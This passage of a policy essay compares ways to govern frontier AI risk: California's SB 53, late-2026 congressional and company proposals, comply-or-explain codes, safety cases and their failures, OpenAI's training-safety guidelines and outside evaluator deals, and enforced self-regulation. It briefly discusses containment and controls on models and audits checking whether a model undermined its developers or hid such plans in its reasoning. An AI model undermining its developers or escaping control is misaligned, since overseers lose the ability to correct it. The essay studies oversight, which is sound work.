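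Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires very little of companies. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary, provided it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. This makes a clear breach embarrassing, but a company can avoid that by promising less.

Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which discourages vague drafting. A judge might treat a framework similarly. But when a law imposes penalties, courts often give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, so a company wouldn't necessarily lose because its framework was vague.

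Legislators can reduce the temptation by specifying more of what a framework must contain. The EU's code of practice asks each company to define measurable levels of risk based on what its model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached, so a company that signs the code can't just promise to be careful. It can still set the levels too high, as with the lax thresholds discussed earlier, but an official can see this and object.

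The incentive to use vague wording is also weaker for a company with a separate duty to keep risk acceptably low, because vague wording offers it little protection and precise wording can help it show what it did. SB 53 does not impose such a duty.

### The proposals of November 2026

Several bills in Congress would give federal officials more power. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. The House's FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of the Act's sponsors has since published an explanation under which more protective state laws could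 stand.

Anthropic has privately given Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, review each large developer regularly and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably, and soon, kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

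This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions but put a heavy burden of proof on the government when the evidence is ambiguous. If test results were as inconclusive as Anthropic's on biological weapons, the department would probably lose.

On 30 November OpenAI and Dario Amodei each published a proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for shared safety standards that limit how far AI can exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a set limit. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will require judgement. But as InfoCom points out, the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

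OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure means better prediction. The rule is less precise than it looks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures, and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. A company's models could therefore become much more capable without approaching a limit, and nobody outside the company would have the information or the authority to object.

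In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves its successors, and a pace of development tied to safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives more detail. Companies would have to assess the risks of training models, using them internally and releasing them. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests, and embedded evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees. The speed limit would make Amodei's recommended wait of 60 to 90 days compulsory.

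The fifth element would allow a block on a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards. This seems broader than the power in Anthropic's draft bill, which applies only when there is a near-term danger of mass harm. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, whereas the draft bill would override some state laws. He would leave liability for negligence and similar wrongs in place, so a company that met every requirement could still have to pay for harm it caused.

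Some critics think this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and has written a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Someone would still have to decide which systems are too powerful. A waiting period would be much easier to enforce, since an inspector would need only two dates and a record of what the company had used the model for.

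Any of these bills would need political support that does not yet exist. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*) expects them to be more willing to regulate AI, though the White House may resist. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) put the Democrats' Senate majority at 56 to 44. Democrats would need four Republican votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need eleven, along with a two-thirds majority in the House.

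## Can a framework combine rules with judgement?

Congress has yet to pass any of these bills, so for now American companies will mostly keep writing and applying their own frameworks. These frameworks can combine precise rules with judgement. People in other fields have done this in several ways, which differ mostly in whom a decision-maker has to convince before going ahead.

### A fixed procedure with an open decision

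The simplest combination is to set the steps by rule and leave the decision to the judgement of the people in charge. The rules specify which tests the company runs and when, who reads the results, who signs off and what the public sees. Anthropic's Risk Reports mostly work like this.

American environmental law has taken the same approach since 1970. Before a federal agency approves a major project, it must study the environmental effects, consider alternatives and answer comments from the public. It may then go ahead even if the effects are severe. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort, the Supreme Court explained that the law doesn't stop an agency from making an unwise decision, as long as the decision is informed.

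The procedure still has some force, because a judge can make the agency redo a careless study, and the agency may quietly drop a plan that would look bad in print. Of these two pressures, only publicity applies to a company with a voluntary framework, but the company's procedure at least records who signed and what they knew.

### Comply or explain

British companies listed on the stock exchange have followed a looser system since the 1990s. A code sets out good practice, such as having different people as chair and chief executive. A company's board may decide to depart from the code if the company publishes its reasons. Shareholders who don't accept the explanation can vote against the directors or sell their shares. In 2008 Marks & Spencer made its chief executive, Stuart Rose, chairman as well and wrote to shareholders to explain why. Some large investors objected publicly, but he kept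 both jobs.

The system depends on companies giving real explanations, and many don't. In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance with the code rose over the period, but companies that departed from it often gave stock explanations, which gave shareholders very little information. Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li found in *Comply or Explain* (2006) that investors seemed to tolerate departures as long as the share price did well, which suggests that few of them were weighing the reasons. A 2009 study for the European Commission also judged the explanations inadequate in over 60 per cent of the departures it examined across Europe.

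The freedom to depart seems to be useful. Arcot and Bruno reported in a related paper that companies that departed for genuine reasons specific to their circumstances performed better than the rest, including those that complied mechanically. This doesn't prove that departing helped them, because well-run companies may also write better explanations.

An AI company could promise certain safeguards for dangerous models and explain publicly whenever it released one without them. But shareholders have votes and their own money at stake, yet they still let poor explanations pass. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt have no vote, and investors would probably forgive a company for skipping safeguards if doing so made money. The arrangement would work better if an independent body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, had to accept the explanation before the company could release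 the model.

### Safety cases

Under a safety case approach, a system is assumed to be unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system may go ahead.

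Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In other hazardous industries, regulators mostly gave companies specific design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt this approach, because a company could follow every rule without asking whether its plant as a whole was safe. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain required the operators of offshore platforms to get a regulator to accept their safety cases.

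Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and sketch what each might contain for a frontier model:

- The scope states which system the case covers, who can use it and which safeguards are in place. Their sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, plus some further training, and calls for a new case once the model outgrows that allowance.
- The objective states how safe is safe enough. In the sketch, the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million a year.
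- The argument explains why the system meets the objective. The sketch uses an "inability argument", which claims that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, and breaks this down into particular dangerous abilities that the model lacks.
- The evidence includes test results, reports by outside red-teamers, experts' advice on where to draw the lines, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to the model's abilities.

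In such a case, Buhl and colleagues would have a company justify its framework as well as show that it followed it. The company would have to explain why a model below its thresholds poses an acceptable risk, which no other design in this section requires. xAI, for instance, would have to defend its lenient limit on dishonesty.

They prefer safety cases to specific rules for reasons close to those Schuett and colleagues give for starting with principles and moving towards rules, and several people worked on both papers. They add that safety cases suit an industry with a few rich developers, as frontier AI currently is, because a safety case is expensive to write and review.

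They acknowledge the disadvantages. Safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, so the public can't easily tell whether a regulator reviewed one properly. Different reviewers may reach different verdicts. A company can get a poor case past a reviewer, just as it can exploit a gap in a rule, and industry can influence the people who review cases as well as those who write rules. Buhl and colleagues also say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

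### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had largely prepared the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main danger, which was that leaking fuel could reach a pipe carrying very hot air.

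The people who prepared the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than thirty years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and a further 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the case without properly checking it, and the Ministry of Defence accepted it, so the developer, the reviewer and the decision-maker all appeared to have done their part.

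Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them much shorter, and have the people who used the aircraft write more of them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that their authors would look for danger. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

Feakins and colleagues worry that safety cases for AI could become "paper safety", their term for documents that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion. Their main complaint is that developers start these cases too late. An aircraft is fit to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the argument. The published sketches of AI safety cases mostly argue, at the point of release, that testers haven't found a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start earlier, for example by asking whether to change the training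 data so that a model learns less about weapons. They also found a sketch that cited evidence for a claim of "no risk" from new kinds of cyberattack without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

Feakins and colleagues report a more basic objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. This fits the research on conflicts of interest, since someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to notice reasons why it is. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Safety cases should work that way, but the Nimrod's came out of the tradition they want AI developers to learn from, so following established methods more closely may be necessary but clearly isn't enough.

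An influential proposal for AI is to review a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. But the combination might work whatever the original purpose of risk cases was. In the mock lawsuit, students who had to list the weaknesses in their own case were far more likely to settle.

### What OpenAI has required so far

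The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made safety cases part of its research in 2024 and has since published several templates for them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic mentioned safety cases in their frameworks. The most important attempt to use them came after the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because models gain complicated new abilities at each stage and nobody can yet assess them as rigorously as an aircraft. It therefore asks for documents that might one day amount to a safety case.

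The guidelines combine this open-ended argument with some definite rules about who decides. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the documents, and that each should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run should pause automatically.

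OpenAI also recommends a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that the project has failed and explain why. This could help prevent paper safety if somebody acts on the explanations. But in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of risks, and would also give the board and technical staff vetoes.

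The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they did not apply to models in use inside the company or by the public. The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November also cover internal use and public release. During research, the company relies mostly on containment because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. As the model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls around it. This is sensible, since showing that a model is safe inside a sealed laboratory does very little to show that it is safe on a customer's computer. But OpenAI's own staff still write the safety argument and decide whether it is good enough.

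Some outsiders can now examine parts of it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that assess AI systems, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access" to its models and systems. Apollo's assignment resembles a test of a safety case, because it will examine four claims:

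1. Training did not reward the model for undermining its developers.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it into doing so.
3. It has not tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using it.
4. If it had planned to, its reasoning would have revealed the plan.

Apollo has six people and four months for the work. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will see some of the safety case documents for six weeks and can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that this falls well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September, and that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The evaluators can't withhold approval, though a bad report from them could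 embarrass the company.

Good reviewers also need staff who will tell them where an argument is weak. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's safety case programme until the company dismissed her and two colleagues around the end of September. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* and warn that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak up or work with outside experts. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI accuses them of passing on sensitive information without following the proper procedures, and that a manager denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but if the remaining staff are afraid, the safety cases will be worse either way.

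### Decisions that bind later decisions

A company could also build its rules from cases. It would publish each important decision with the facts and reasons. In later similar cases, it would have to decide the same way or point to a difference that justifies a different result, which common-law judges call distinguishing a case. This method gives the casuist's comparisons some force, because a decision-maker can't ignore an awkward precedent.

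Meta, the owner of Facebook, has something similar for disputes about what people post. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, publishes its decisions, and under its charter members are to treat earlier decisions on similar facts as highly persuasive. Meta has to carry out the board's decision about a particular post but may reject its advice on policy. Precedents bind a company only weakly if it can rewrite the rules they interpret, as Meta did in January 2025 when it relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later complained that Meta had announced the change hastily.

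If AI companies adopted this design, an outside panel would ideally make the decisions. Even if executives made them, a critic could compare each decision with the previous one. Companies could build up precedents faster by pooling their decisions. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could keep the shared record of decisions.

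### Enforced self-regulation

None of these designs settles who will punish a company that ignores it. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an answer in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which they called enforced self-regulation. It works as follows:

1. Each company writes rules for its own operations.
2. A regulator hears comments from outsiders, then approves the rules or sends them back as too weak.
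3. Once the regulator approves them, the company's own rules bind it in law.
4. An independent group inside the company checks compliance. If managers overrule the group, its director has to tell the regulator.
5. The regulator audits this group and prosecutes serious breaches.

American coal mines already follow part of this model. The operator of an underground mine writes a roof-support plan suited to the local rock. A federal agency approves the plan and can penalise the operator for breaking it.

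Under California's Senate Bill 53, companies write their own rules and the state enforces them without having to approve them first. Ayres and Braithwaite thought approval was essential because companies would otherwise write lax rules. They also recognised that approving a separate set of rules for every company would be expensive, and that the internal group might side with its employer. The expense matters less for AI because there are so few frontier companies.

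### One model under six arrangements

Suppose a company wants to release a new model that passes most of the quick biology tests. This is worrying because the tests measure knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen. A laboratory trial with novices would settle whether the model gives them real help, but it would take six months, and a competitor released a similar model last week. Anthropic has faced much the same ambiguity.

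Some invented numbers show why the quick tests don't settle it. Say the company's experts began by thinking there was a 20 per cent chance that the model could guide a novice to a working weapon. Suppose 95 per cent of models with this ability would pass the tests, but so would 60 per cent of models without it. After a pass, the probability that the model is dangerous is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.28

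The pass raised the estimate only from 20 to 28 per cent. A failure would have lowered it to about 3 per cent, so tests like these can be very reassuring when a model fails them, even though a pass provides little evidence.

| Arrangement | What the company must do | What could go wrong | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule: no release after a pass until the trial clears the model | Wait six months | The model may be harmless, and staff may test the next one less thoroughly | Anyone who can see the scores and the release date |
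| Unreviewed judgement | Nothing except decide | Leaders treat the doubt and the competitor's release as reasons to go ahead | Perhaps some staff; the public only after harm |
| Fixed procedure, open decision | Run the tests, get the signatures and publish a report | Everyone completes every step, and the leaders still make a bad decision | Readers can spot a missing step but can't stop the release |
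| Comply or explain | Wait, or publish reasons for not waiting | The company gives a stock reason, such as that similar models are already available | Researchers, journalists and investors, probably after the release |
| Safety case | Convince a reviewer that this release is safe enough | The reviewer is friendly, rushed or unable to see the raw results | A good reviewer, before the release |
| Binding earlier decisions | Follow the decision on the last similar model or explain the difference | The last decision was too lax | Anyone who reads both decisions |

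The safety case gives the company more options than the strict rule does. The company can no longer argue that the model is unable to help a novice, so it has to argue that its filters would block that help. If the filters aren't good enough, it could limit the release, for example to hospitals and universities whose staff it has checked. The strict rule would keep the model from these users too, unless it already included an exception for them.

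The competitor's release should make no difference under the strict rule. It also makes no difference to a safety case whose objective limits the total risk from the company's own model. But if the objective limits only the risk the company adds to what is already there, the competitor's model becomes part of the argument. A careful reviewer would then ask for evidence that people can get the same help from the competitor's model, and that its filters are no better than the company's.

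Under enforced self-regulation, the company would have needed the regulator's approval to choose the easier objective. If executives overruled the internal compliance group and released the model, the group's director would have to report them.

### What to fix and what to leave open

Rules suit the parts of a framework that come up repeatedly and that an outsider can check with a calendar or a list of names. These include when the company tests its models, when it publishes the results, who must sign, and how much notice it gives before amending the framework. They also include an automatic pause after an unanswered alert.

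A company can't usefully decide in advance how to weigh an inconclusive trial, whether a safety argument is strong, or whether a new ability is dangerous in combination with an old one. But it can set a rule for what happens if reviewers can't agree. Like Anthropic's old ASL-3 rule, the framework in the biology example could require stronger filters until the company has ruled out the danger.

Many people who distrust procedure would say that a company can follow its procedures perfectly while the risk grows. Suppose its reviewers always ask whether a new model is much more dangerous than the last, and each model is 20 per cent more dangerous. Every review could truthfully conclude that the difference was small. After ten releases the risk would be about six times what it was at the start (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), even though the reviewers had signed off every release.

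David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, blamed the company's problems on its culture. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his complaint that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Both could be true, since a company can improve its procedure every year and still give people too little time to think.

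Better procedures can answer part of this objection. A framework could limit the total risk as well as the increase from one model to the next, and new reviewers could assess the risk from scratch after every few models. Reviewers might notice that the risk had grown sixfold if they compared the newest model with the first one, but they would be unlikely to if they had only seen the previous model.
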